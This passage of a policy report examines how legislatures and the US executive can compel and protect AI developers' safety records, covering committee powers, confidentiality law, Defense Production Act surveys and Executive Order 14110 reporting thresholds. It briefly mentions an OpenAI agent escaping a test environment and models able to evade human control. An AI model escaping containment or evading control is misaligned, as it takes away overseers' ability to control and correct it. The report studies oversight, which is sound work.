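The committee had more influence on future law. On October 12 its Labor chair, Jo Briskey, and its Liberal deputy chair, Jonno Duniam, wrote to Albanese recommending independent safety audits and compulsory incident reports with clear deadlines, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. On November 10 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its own rapid review of the breach. It promised a regulator that could evaluate models and impose significant penalties,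 and it plans to introduce a bill in 2027. It is also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system.

The committee's final report made 46 recommendations, according to *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a note by the law firm Piper Alderman. The report proposed placing evaluators with "employee-like access" inside frontier developers and creating a permanent parliamentary committee on AI. It also recommended that regulators not use a company's compulsory incident report to penalize that company, though they could still investigate independently. This would reduce companies' incentive to stay silent, but it could make penalties harder to impose when the company's report is the only good evidence.

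### Comparison with Congress

| | United Kingdom | Australia | US Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to compel | Committees can summon, but the House can in practice only reprimand | Committees can summon, and either house can jail or fine | Committees can subpoena, but enforcement usually depends on prosecutors or courts |
| Reach over frontier developers | Strong for Google DeepMind, weak for executives who stay abroad | Mostly limited to staff and subsidiaries in Australia | Strong, because most of the leading developers are American |
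| Technical staff | Small committee teams, part-time specialist advisers and a parliamentary science office | A committee secretariat and the parliamentary library | Larger committee staffs, plus technologists at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor |
| Public record | Committees usually publish transcripts and written evidence promptly | Similar, plus documents that ministers table | Hearings are public, but printed records can take months and companies' replies may stay private |

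Congress's main advantage is its reach. A Senate committee could subpoena Altman at home, while the Australian committee had to accept the witness he sent. None of the three legislatures has the staff to search OpenAI's records, which total about 50 petabytes for this review alone. The Australian proposal for embedded evaluators is partly a response to that problem.

Legal orders secured Murdoch's appearance and the Facebook documents, and both recipients were in London. In the AI cases, publicity had more effect than legal power. The open letter carried no penalty, but it led Google to disclose when it had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to the AI Security Institute. Developers avoided Australian committees' questions in 2024, but OpenAI was much more forthcoming in 2026. A national scandal and OpenAI's wish to do business in Australia explain the change better than the committees' powers, which were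 much the same in both years. The tabled emails are a mixed case, because ministers answer to Parliament, but Information Age describes a senator's request rather than a formal order.

The committee could question Kwon about Medicare only because OpenAI had chosen to report the breach. Australia's planned reporting law would make such reports mandatory, and EU law already lets the European Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models.

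## Keeping model information secret once it is handed over

OpenAI had a plausible reason not to publish the raw logs that Casar wanted. It would have a weaker reason to stop a committee from inspecting them privately, if the committee could be trusted to keep them secret. How carefully a committee needs to protect a record depends mainly on what someone could do with a stolen copy.

### What a leak could do

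A leak of the model weights would be the worst kind, because a thief could run the model without its safeguards and pass on copies that the developer could never recover.

A security plan describes where the developer keeps the model weights, who can access them and which weaknesses remain. Thieves could use it to plan a break-in. The developer can fix the weaknesses after a leak, but only if it learns of the leak in time.

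Test records range from harmless to dangerous. Few people could misuse a model's score of 40 out of 100 on questions about a pathogen. The model's answers might help someone make the pathogen, and the prompts that got past its safeguards would work for others until the developer blocked them. Leaked questions also spoil a test, because later models may learn the answers in training.

Incident logs can expose passwords and victims' data, and any of these records may reveal trade secrets, such as how a developer trains its models. A company can lose trade secret protection as soon as the information is published. Otherwise, that protection can last indefinitely, whereas patents typically expire after about 20 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Trade Secrets Law in the United States* (2023).

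A committee's needs don't follow the same order. The committee needs a summary to know what to ask for, but because the company writes the summary, the committee also needs test results and dated logs to check it. It needs parts of a security plan only if the company promised particular protections.

### Why a committee rarely needs the weights

A committee checking whether Larkfield AI, the invented company from the earlier examples, finished its tests on time would learn more from a test log and a signed approval than from the model's weights. The weights don't show when the tests were finished. To learn anything from them, the committee would have to run the model, which takes expensive hardware and engineers that committees don't have. Handing over the weights would also create another copy that could be stolen.

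Answering some questions, such as whether a safeguard works, requires access to the model. An outside tester can send prompts to the model while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can also let the tester switch off safeguards or retrain the model on those servers.

The company might give the tester a different version of the model from the one it released. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can help detect this. If the tester watches the company calculate the hashes of both files and the hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical. But developers often compress a model before release to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash. The tester would then need records of what the company changed.

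### What protects secrets in Congress

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from federal agencies, but it does not apply to Congress. A rival company therefore can't use it to get a committee's copy of a developer's test log.

Federal law restricts Congress less than the executive branch in releasing a company's model information. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose confidential business information without legal authority, but lawyers generally read it as covering the executive branch, not members of Congress or their aides. The Speech or Debate Clause also protects members who disclose secrets as part of their legislative work. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. The Supreme Court held in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that the clause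 protected the reading, but not his arrangements for a private publisher to print the papers.

A senator could therefore read a developer's security plan aloud at a hearing, and the developer could not sue the senator. A court would also be unlikely to stop the disclosure beforehand. The D.C. Circuit explained in *Federal Trade Commission v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corporation* (1980) that courts may not block the release of information Congress holds, at least when the release serves a valid legislative purpose. A senator who privately gave the plan to a reporter would have weaker protection.

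Each chamber can punish its own members and staff, and Senate rules allow a senator to be expelled, or an aide dismissed, for disclosing confidential committee business. House rules require a committee to vote before it releases evidence taken in a closed session. However, they also give every House member access to most committee records, so a log that a developer sends to one committee may be available to all 435 members. A new chair also may not feel bound by a predecessor's promises, which matters for anything a company hands over shortly before January 2027.

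### What protects secrets in an agency

FOIA does apply to agencies, but one of its exemptions covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. Courts used to ask whether releasing the information would substantially harm the company's competitive position. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court adopted an easier test for companies to meet. Under that test, information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

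A developer can lose this protection through carelessness. Crowell & Moring's *Protecting Sensitive Data During Congressional Inquiries* advises companies to mark confidential business information clearly and treat it consistently as nonpublic. This is sensible for agency submissions too, though a "confidential" label would not protect information the developer has already published, such as a system card.

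The exemption only permits an agency to withhold a record, but the Trade Secrets Act can require the agency to do so. A company can sue to stop a release that would violate the Act.

Secrecy rules can also keep information from other agencies. The Justice Department's *Disclosure of Confidential Business Records* (1980) concluded that the federal road safety agency could not give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) secrets it had collected from carmakers under a safety law. The department reasoned that companies report more honestly when they don't expect an enforcement agency to read the report. It had some evidence for this. After the Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that the FTC could subpoena companies' own copies of their census reports, some firms answered census surveys less fully and the statistics became less accurate. Congress changed the law in 1962.

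The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) depends on AI developers' cooperation. Developers may tell it less if they expect their answers to reach the FTC, which subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026.

### When an agency may share with a committee

FOIA's exemptions do not authorize an agency to withhold information from Congress. Under the Justice Department's opinion, a request from a congressional committee acting within its jurisdiction also counts as legal authority to disclose under the Trade Secrets Act. The remaining obstacle is usually a secrecy rule in the statute under which the agency collected the information.

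The leading case began in 1975, when Representative John Moss asked the FTC for Ashland Oil's estimates of its natural gas reserves. The FTC refused his first request, which he made as an individual member, but agreed after he asked again about three weeks later as chair of a House subcommittee. Ashland sued, arguing that the FTC Act barred the agency from making trade secrets public and that anything given to Congress would inevitably become public. The D.C. Circuit rejected the argument in *Ashland Oil, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1976) because Ashland had not shown that the subcommittee would publish the data. Courts presume that committees will handle such material responsibly.

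Two years later, Exxon and two other companies asked for more protection for data on their uranium holdings. They wanted ten days' notice before the FTC gave Congress anything, and an assurance that no committee would publish the data without a majority vote. In *Exxon Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission* (1978), the D.C. Circuit refused both requests because it did not want to delay a legitimate investigation or write rules for Congress. But it required the FTC to tell Congress when material was confidential, and to release trade secrets only on a formal request from a committee, a subcommittee or an authorized chair. Under that rule, Casar could not have obtained a developer's trade secrets from the FTC by writing on his own behalf.

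The court made an exception for companies that had submitted information under an agreement promising them notice, so a developer negotiating with CAISI should get such a promise in writing. Notice gives the company time to ask the committee for a private inspection, and it need not slow Congress much. The FTC told the court in the Owens-Corning case that it had almost always given the full ten days' notice.

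Congress has since written the rule for the FTC into law. *When Congress Seeks Cos. Nonpublic Info From Regulators* (2022), an article from the law firm Covington, quotes a provision that lets the agency give confidential information to either chamber or to any committee or subcommittee. When Congress requests a company's confidential information, the FTC must immediately notify the company. If the FTC collected incident records from OpenAI, a committee would have a fairly clear way to get them.

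### Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act

Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act (DPA), reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, protects information the President collects under the Act. It covers anything the President considers confidential and anything for which the company requests confidential treatment, and the company does not have to prove that the information is a trade secret. Nobody may publish or disclose this information unless the President determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". A willful violation carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

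Section 705(d) strongly protects a developer's information from public disclosure. FOIA separately exempts records that another statute requires agencies to withhold, and the government could argue that section 705(d) is such a statute. However, the exception in section 705(d) lets the President release one company's test results and keep a rival's secret.

It is unclear whether section 705(d) also keeps information from Congress. In *Ashland* and *Exxon*, the court interpreted a ban on making secrets public and reasoned that giving secrets to a committee did not make them public. Section 705(d) bars the government from disclosing information at all and does not mention Congress.

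The general rule's history helps the executive branch's argument. In 1953 Congress added a paragraph on the files of the Office of Price Stabilization, a Korean War agency, which barred disclosure "except [to] the Congress or any duly authorized committee thereof". A President could argue that Congress knew how to exempt itself and chose not to in the general rule. The evidence is fairly weak because the general rule dates from 1950 and the later paragraph dealt with one agency's old files. Congress repealed that paragraph in 1992.

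Moss fought over nearly identical wording in the same autumn as the Ashland dispute. His subcommittee subpoenaed reports filed by exporters whom Arab countries had asked to join their boycott of Israel. Commerce Secretary Rogers Morton refused because the export control law barred disclosure unless withholding the reports was contrary to the national interest. The Attorney General agreed that the rule applied to Congress, but three law professors chosen by the subcommittee disagreed. The subcommittee voted to hold Morton in contempt.

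According to his letter in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Arab Boycott* (1975), Morton first supplied statistical summaries, then offered copies of the reports without company names and transaction details, and finally offered complete copies if the subcommittee kept them confidential. Moss objected that a pledge of secrecy would prevent him from passing evidence to prosecutors and would unconstitutionally limit Congress. A White House memo in the same file records an aide's admission that giving Moss the reports in confidence was "tantamount to sending a press release to the Washington Post."

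In December Morton agreed to hand over the documents under Congress's confidentiality rules, and the full committee accepted 12–0, according to JTA's *Morton Bows to Congress Demands*. The settlement left the legal question unanswered, though Congress later resolved it for export records. The current export control statute requires the Commerce Department to give those records to committees with jurisdiction on request, but Section 705(d) has no such provision.

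A committee that wants a report filed under the DPA would do better to request it from the developer than from the government. Section 705(d) restricts disclosure of the government's copy, but its wording does not clearly stop a company from sharing its own information. The committee could also ask the President to determine that disclosure serves the national defense, but a President who wanted to protect the company could refuse.

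The protection may also depend on whether the DPA remains in force. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that most of the DPA's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026 unless Congress renewed them. The DPA preserves prosecutions for offenses committed before it expires, but a developer could be less confident that it would protect against a later leak. The Trade Secrets Act would still apply.

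### Ways to inspect records safely

The simplest precaution is to let aides read a record without keeping a copy. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Investigations* describes how the Justice Department settled a 1991 dispute with a House subcommittee by letting one or more members review a legal memo it had refused to release. This arrangement suits short documents. The agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and an aide who spent 30 seconds on each would need over 580 hours. For records of that size, the committee should insist on a computer with search tools and no internet connection. The committee should also record each file's hash so that it can later tell whether the company has altered the file.

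In a closed session, members can question a witness about material too sensitive for a public hearing. Senate rules allow committees to close hearings to protect certain trade secrets. But everyone in the room learns the secret, the committee has to protect the transcript too, and outside experts who might recognize a false answer don't hear the testimony.

It makes sense to restrict security plans and dangerous biology results to aides with security clearances, who have passed a background check, and to secure government facilities, which keep out phones and other recording devices. But a clearance doesn't make a company's secrets classified, so leaking them may not carry the penalties for leaking classified information. The government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. Classification would also make it harder for the committee to publish its findings. Few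 aides have both a clearance and the technical knowledge to question a developer's tests.

Redaction lets a committee keep a copy with the dangerous details removed. The company should supply a log of each deletion's location, length and reason. A committee can't judge those reasons from the log alone, but a trusted reader can check a random sample against the original. If a fifth of the deletions were unjustified, a sample of ten would have about an 89% chance of including at least one. If only 2% were unjustified, the chance would fall to about 18%, so the sample could easily miss a few well-placed deletions.

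An outside examiner can read everything and report only conclusions to the committee. This exposes the secrets to very few people and brings in expertise that the committee lacks, but members have to trust an analysis they can't repeat. The terms of access matter, as the limits and redactions in METR's work at OpenAI showed. The committee should choose the examiner and write the questions, and the agreement should let the examiner report every refusal of access. The examiner should also explain the reasoning behind each conclusion in as much detail as security allows, because members can learn almost nothing from a bare statement that "the safeguards were adequate".

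A committee could combine these methods as follows:

| Information | Recipient | Place | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of tests and risks | The committee and usually the public | Committee files | Full written copy |
| Test results | Committee members and assigned aides | Committee files, with a closed session for sensitive results | Scores, dates and model versions, without dangerous questions or answers |
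| Dangerous test details | Government testers or an outside examiner | Secure government facility or the developer's offices | Full records read on site, with written conclusions for the committee |
| Incident logs | Assigned aides and an outside examiner | Reading room with offline search tools | Timestamped logs with passwords and personal data removed, plus a redaction log |
| Security plans | One or two cleared aides and a security specialist | Secure government facility or the developer's offices | Relevant parts read on site, with a finding for each promised protection |
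| Model weights | Nobody outside the developer | The developer's own servers | Supervised testing, with hashes to confirm the version |

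## What the Defense Production Act lets the President demand

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the President demand many of the records a congressional committee might want from an AI developer, such as test logs, without a vote in Congress or the company's consent. A committee may wait more than a year for such records, as the Senate did for documents from Backpage. In 2024 the Commerce Department used section 705 to question AI developers. That effort lasted about a year and was the closest the federal government has come to requiring regular safety reports from them.

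### The Act's three titles

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950 to help the Truman administration supply the Korean War. The Act had seven titles then, and three remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

Title I lets the government put its orders ahead of those from a company's other customers. An official attaches a priority rating and a delivery date to a contract, and the company has to accept the order and fill it first. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration both used the DPA during the COVID-19 pandemic, including to prioritize vaccine contracts.

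Title III lets the government pay companies to expand production, through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and promises to buy. President Trump invoked it for minerals in 2025 and for natural gas in 2026.

Section 705 belongs to Title VII, which also contains the definitions, the expiry date and several separate powers, such as blocking certain foreign takeovers. The government can therefore demand information from a company without buying anything from it, lending it money or giving it a priority order.

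### Who has to answer, and what they have to provide

Section 705 covers "any person", which under the Act includes individuals, companies, other organized groups, and state and local governments. The person does not need a government contract. The President could question a frontier developer, the company that rents it computing power, the firm that tests its models, or one of its engineers.

The U.S. Code allows the President to obtain information, require reports and recordkeeping, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. These powers go further than a congressional subpoena, which can't obtain records that don't exist. Larkfield AI, the invented company from the earlier examples, had no dated record of its own tests. Under section 705, the President could order it to keep one from now on.

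The power to inspect also covers "property", so officials could visit a data center to see whether a promised lock or camera was there. It is less clear whether they could insist on examining the model weights, and the government does not seem to have tried.

The President may make these demands "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". A regulation suits a continuing duty that applies to many companies, and a subpoena suits a request for a particular witness or set of documents. A questionnaire sent to selected companies can fall under "otherwise".

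People who receive a subpoena may bring a lawyer and make their own record of their testimony. A company does not have to take its original records to the government if it provides a copy that it certifies under oath or agrees with the government on a statement of what the records contain. An agreed statement might suit a developer whose logs are full of passwords, but officials would have to trust it or check it against the originals.

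### What the demand must be for

Under section 705, the President may demand only what is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or the administration" of the DPA and the rules and orders issued under it. For example, if Commerce had put an Army chip order ahead of a manufacturer's other orders, it could clearly ask how many chips the factory could make each week. The words "in his discretion" leave much of the judgment to the President, but they do not let him demand information from any company on any subject.

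A 2003 amendment confirmed that the President may collect information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The government therefore doesn't need a particular order or suspected violation before it sends a survey. The Act defines "national defense" broadly, covering military and energy production, homeland security, space, and the protection of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. Lawyers disagree about whether the definition is broad enough for the President to require regular reports on AI safety tests.

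The President must also issue regulations that limit the use of this power. Before an inquiry begins, a competent official must define its scope and purpose, and the government must make sure that "no adequate and authoritative data are available from any Federal or other responsible agency."

The second limit could matter for AI. A developer's published system card would not prevent a survey, because a company is not an agency. But if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already tested a model for its ability to help make biological weapons, the developer could argue that Commerce should use those results before asking for more. Commerce could reply that CAISI had tested an earlier version, or that its agreement with the developer did not cover the question. A competent survey team would check whether CAISI's results already answered the question before sending a survey.

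Section 705 does not require a declared war or national emergency, so the President could send an AI survey without one, provided that the survey had a defined purpose connected to the Act. Title I doesn't require a declaration either, although the Congressional Research Service notes that a bill now before Congress, the DPA Modernization Act, would require a declared emergency or disaster for priority orders.

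### What happens if a company refuses

A person who willfully refuses a valid demand faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. In 1992, Congress raised the fine from $1,000 to its current level. A general federal sentencing law can raise it to $200,000 for a company. Even that is very little for a frontier developer, and the possibility of prison is more likely to concern the executive who decides to refuse.

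The government can also ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena. Anyone who disobeys the court's order can be held in contempt, and the penalties may be much heavier than the statutory fine. Under section 706, the President can seek an injunction against anyone who violates the Act, so the government can enforce a regulation or survey as well as a subpoena.

The President has an advantage over Congress because the executive branch can go straight to a judge, without a vote like the one the Senate needed in the Backpage case. The company could still contest the demand, so answers might not come quickly.

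The false-statements law that covers some answers to Congress also covers false answers to a DPA demand, because it applies to any matter within the executive branch's jurisdiction. Its maximum penalty of five years in prison is a much stronger deterrent than the DPA's penalty for refusing to answer.

### Why Commerce can use the power and Congress cannot

Presidents seldom send these demands themselves. Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in 2012, delegates Title VII powers to agency heads for the DPA work they carry out, and lets them pass those powers to their staff. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the industrial surveys. BIS also administers export controls, so some of its staff already know the chip industry well.

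Section 705 gives its powers to the President alone, and section 706 gives the Attorney General control of all litigation under the Act. A committee chair who cited section 705 in a letter to OpenAI would add nothing to the letter's legal force. The chair could urge the administration to use the power, but could not require it to without a change in the law.

### An ordinary survey, from purpose to report

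BIS normally uses section 705 for less controversial subjects than AI. On November 16, 2026, the Pentagon announced a joint survey with BIS on additive manufacturing (3D printing). The armed forces want to print spare parts where they need them, including parts that nobody makes anymore. But before they can use a printed part, someone has to approve the raw material, the machine's settings, the software and the part's final shape. This can take years and is especially hard on small companies, according to the Pentagon's announcement, reproduced in Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026).

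The survey therefore began with a defined problem. BIS's regulations require it to confirm that a survey's purpose falls within the DPA and that the questions do not ask for data it can already get in adequate form. Federal paperwork law generally requires the White House budget office to approve questionnaires for ten or more people or companies. BIS then sends the survey with a deadline. Recipients can ask for more time, or for an exemption if, for example, they have no connection with the subject.

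The 2026 survey went to roughly 500 manufacturers and covers their capital spending, how much they use their machines, where they get metal powder and other raw materials, and how they connect their software. The Pentagon plans to use the answers to set purchasing policy, agree on common standards across the armed forces and decide where to invest. BIS usually publishes combined survey results, which describe an industry without revealing any one company's figures.

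*The Pentagon and Commerce Department Solicit AM Data Nationwide*, an article on the trade site 3DPrint.com, suggests that many recipients depend on the Pentagon for business and would not want to offend it by refusing to answer. It also predicts that some will answer nervously, because Commerce's leaders face accusations of overlooking transfers of American technology to China. A frontier AI developer might have the same worry about sharing its security plans. Legal penalties for leaks help, but a company also has to trust the people receiving its secrets to protect them.

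This survey falls well within section 705 because it covers what an industry can make and what prevents the military from buying it. The surveys that resulted from President Biden's executive order on AI covered far fewer companies and asked about the dangers of their products as well as the companies' capacity.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, three months after the first companies made their voluntary commitments at the White House. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly trained models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were models that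 could evade human control, enable powerful cyberattacks or help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction. A model could qualify even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

Developers had to report on three subjects:

- their current and planned training of such models, including how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and possessed the model weights, and how they guarded them;
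- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to make the model safer.

Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, developers had to report any test results they already had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and the use of software to influence real or virtual events. The order did not require companies to run any particular test, and it gave Commerce no power to stop a release.

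The order let Commerce ask for evidence on several subjects of the July 2023 commitments, including red-teaming and the protection of model weights. Its questions also covered models kept for internal use that met the order's technical conditions, including any like the research model behind most of the activity in the 2026 Hugging Face attack.

The order separately required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. This gave Commerce a second way to find large training projects. A developer might keep a new model secret, but it would still need tens of thousands of chips, and their owner would have to report them.

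Commerce could decide which models and clusters to cover. Until it did, the order set interim thresholds. BIS proposed a slightly different set in September 2024:

| | Executive Order 14110 | BIS proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | More than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data are mainly biological sequences | More than 10^26 operations |
| Computing cluster | Peak capacity of 10^20 operations a second in one data center, with connections faster than 100 gigabits a second | Peak capacity above 10^20 operations a second, with connections faster than 300 gigabits a second |
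| Reporting interval | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter |
| Plans | Ongoing and planned training | Activities planned for the next six months |

The much lower threshold for biology covered specialized models trained on data such as DNA or protein sequences. These models can help someone design something dangerous even when they are far smaller than a general-purpose chatbot. BIS left that threshold out of its proposed rule, which would have made the rule simpler but less useful for finding these models.

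### How much computing the thresholds allow

The two main thresholds are 10^20 operations per second for a cluster's maximum speed and 10^26 operations for the total computation a developer uses to train one model.

Suppose Larkfield has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second. Its peak speed is:

100,000 × 10^15 = 10^20 operations a second

No cluster runs at its peak for a whole training run. Chips wait for data and for results from other chips, and some break. Meta reported using 38% to 43% of its chips' peak speed to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, so 40% is a reasonable assumption. Larkfield's working speed is then 4 × 10^19 operations a second, and the time it needs to reach the training threshold is:

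10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2,500,000 seconds, or about 29 days

A company with a quarter as many chips would need about 116 days. It would have to report the training run once it planned to exceed 10^26 operations, but not its cluster. A company with ten times as many chips could finish in under three days.

Larkfield's cluster would fall under the order, which covered clusters with a capacity of 10^20 operations a second, but not under the proposed rule, which required more than 10^20. Whether a cluster is covered also depends on the type of arithmetic counted. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip when Biden signed the order, performs just under 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers. A company with 100,000 of them would be just below the cluster threshold on the 16-bit count and well above it on the 8-bit count. A reporting rule needs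 to specify which count to use, or companies will choose the one that keeps them below the threshold.

Published figures suggest which models the training threshold would have covered. The figures for GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 come from their developers, OpenAI and Meta. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks training compute, estimated the figures for GPT-4 and Grok 3. Those estimates could be far from the true values because the developers have not disclosed enough to calculate them exactly. The last column shows how long Larkfield's cluster would take to do the same amount of training.

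| Model | Year released | Training operations | Compared with 10^26 | Time on Larkfield's cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 0.3% | About 2 hours |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 2 × 10^25 | 20% | About 6 days |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% | 11 days |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | About 4–5 × 10^26 | 4 to 5 times as much | 4 to 5 months |

GPT-4, the best-known model when Biden signed the order, was trained with about a fifth of the compute needed to reach the threshold. The order was aimed at the next generation of models. xAI released Grok 3, probably one of the first public models above the threshold, in February 2025, a month after the order ended.

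A compute threshold is easy to apply before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model can do. Because these thresholds become outdated, the order required Commerce to update its technical conditions regularly.

### The survey of January 2024

On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced that her department was using the DPA to survey AI companies. She said the survey required them to tell the government whenever they trained a new large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and to share their safety data. Three days later the White House listed the survey among the tasks agencies had completed under the order.

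BIS later called it a pilot survey. The government did not publish the recipients' names or answers, and section 705(d) protects information that companies submit in confidence. In October 2024 the White House said that companies had told Commerce about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. This suggests at least some companies complied with all the main parts of the order.

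Much less is known about how well the companies complied. The White House did not disclose whether every recipient replied, how complete the replies were, or whether BIS checked them against other information. No public enforcement case followed, which could mean that the companies cooperated or that Commerce did not press those that didn't. To judge the survey, a committee would need the number of recipients, the number of full replies and the dates they arrived. BIS could provide those without revealing anything about a particular model.

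### The rule BIS proposed

A survey is an awkward way to run a permanent reporting system because the agency has to decide whom to ask and keep asking. On September 11, 2024, BIS published a proposed rule that would have required companies to report without being asked. It would have applied to Americans, companies organized under U.S. law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. BIS expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

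Each company would have had to email BIS every quarter if it was conducting a training run or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to within six months. The deadlines would have been April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up questions.

The questions would have covered the same three subjects as the order, plus other information on a model's safety and reliability or on risks to national security. That last category might have allowed BIS to ask about incidents, which the order did not specifically mention. One example is an agent escaping from a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. But a company would not necessarily have had to report such an escape until BIS asked.

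Suppose Larkfield decided in March to start a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations on July 1. Its cluster would finish the run in about 58 days, in late August. Because the rule covered plans as well as past activity, Larkfield would have had to notify BIS by April 15. BIS could have sent its questions that week and received answers by mid-May, six weeks before training began. If companies had to report only past activity, BIS might not have heard about the run until October 15, when Larkfield could already have released the model.

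Larkfield would have had to keep writing to BIS after the run ended. A company that had reported an activity would have had to confirm, in each of the next seven quarters, that it had nothing new to report. If an email did not arrive, BIS would have known that the company had missed a deadline and would not have had to guess whether it had stopped training large models.

The rule would still have depended heavily on the companies' honesty. BIS could have compared a reported training run with the size of the company's cluster, and perhaps with chip sales or electricity use, but it would have had more trouble checking red-team results. A developer could have reported truthfully that it found no serious danger after a short and undemanding test. BIS would have needed the test plan, and staff who understood it, to discover that the test was weak.

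### The end of the order

BIS accepted comments on the proposed rule until October 11, 2024, but did not finalize it before Biden left office. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, and the reporting system ended before most of the models it was designed for had appeared. On January 23, he ordered officials to review everything agencies had done under the order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy of removing barriers to American AI leadership.

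Trump's revocation withdrew an instruction to use section 705 for AI but did not change the section itself. He or a later president could issue another instruction without asking Congress, and BIS could build on the 2024 questions, a draft rule and the public comments. But relying on an executive order for long-term oversight is risky, because a new president can end the reporting requirement, as Trump did.

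### When the power expires

A future president could use section 705 for AI only while Congress kept it in force. The DPA has had an expiry date, or sunset, since 1950, and Congress has renewed some part of it at least 53 times, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* exempts only four sections of the Act from expiring. They limit what the President may do without Congress's authorization, legally protect companies that obey DPA orders, and govern voluntary agreements with industry and the review of foreign investments. Section 705 is not one of them, so it expires with most of the Act.

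In 2018 Congress set the expiry date at September 30, 2025. It missed that date during a government shutdown, and the DPA's temporary powers lapsed for about six weeks. Since then Congress has renewed them for a few months at a time:

| Law | When it became law | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Public Law 119-37, which ended the shutdown | November 12, 2025 | January 30, 2026 |
| National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 | December 2025 | September 30, 2026 |
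| Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027 (H.R. 6500) | September 2, 2026 | December 11, 2026 |

The first date comes from *House Bill 5371* (2025) on Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation. The latest extension appears in the bill that the House took up on September 1, which is printed in the Congressional Record (2026). Section 2004 of that bill replaces "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026" in the DPA's termination clause. The House was voting on whether to accept the Senate's text unchanged, so the version Congress passed contained the same words. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) confirms that Trump signed it the next day.

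Another extension was likely but not certain in early December. The same law funds the government until December 11, and the White House suggested another stopgap that could run through March 31, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. Democrats wanted any deal to restrict money for the war with Iran. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reported that talks were still open shortly before the deadline. A new funding law would not renew the DPA unless Congress also changed the termination date again, as it did in September.

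If Congress missed the deadline, the government could argue that it may keep collecting information, because section 705 grants the President its powers "while this chapter is in effect and for a period of two years thereafter". On that reading, BIS could keep sending surveys until December 2028. The phrase would have very little effect if section 705 always expired on the same day as the rest of the Act.

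A company could answer that the termination clause ends section 705 itself, including the two extra years. It could also point out that any demand must still help enforce or administer the DPA, and that little is left to administer once Titles I and III have expired. The government would have a stronger case for demanding records about an old violation than for starting a new AI reporting program. Courts do not seem to have settled the question.

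Congress has sometimes renewed the DPA retroactively after a lapse. The act expired in October 1990, and Congress renewed it the following August with effect from the date of expiry. It did the same in October 1992 for a lapse that had begun in March. If a developer ignored a survey during a lapse, Congress might therefore restore the duty to answer later, although the Constitution would prevent the government from punishing the developer for a refusal that was not a crime at the time.

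The 500 manufacturers in the 3D-printing survey could face this uncertainty soon, because BIS and the Pentagon launched the survey only 25 days before section 705 was due to expire. Section 706 preserves cases over violations before a lapse, so a company that willfully missed a deadline before December 11 could still face prosecution. A company whose deadline fell after that date would have a better excuse for waiting to see what Congress did.

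## The legal limits on using the Defense Production Act for AI reporting

If Congress renews the Defense Production Act (DPA) and a president orders AI developers to report again, a developer could refuse and argue in court that section 705 does not cover AI safety. An executive order can bind a private company only if the Constitution or Congress gives the President the authority. *The AI Executive Order*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, questioned whether the DPA gave President Biden enough authority for his 2023 order. No court appears to have ruled on AI reporting under the DPA. The companies are not known to have challenged the 2024 survey, and President Trump revoked the order before the Commerce Department finished its rule.

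### The case for the government

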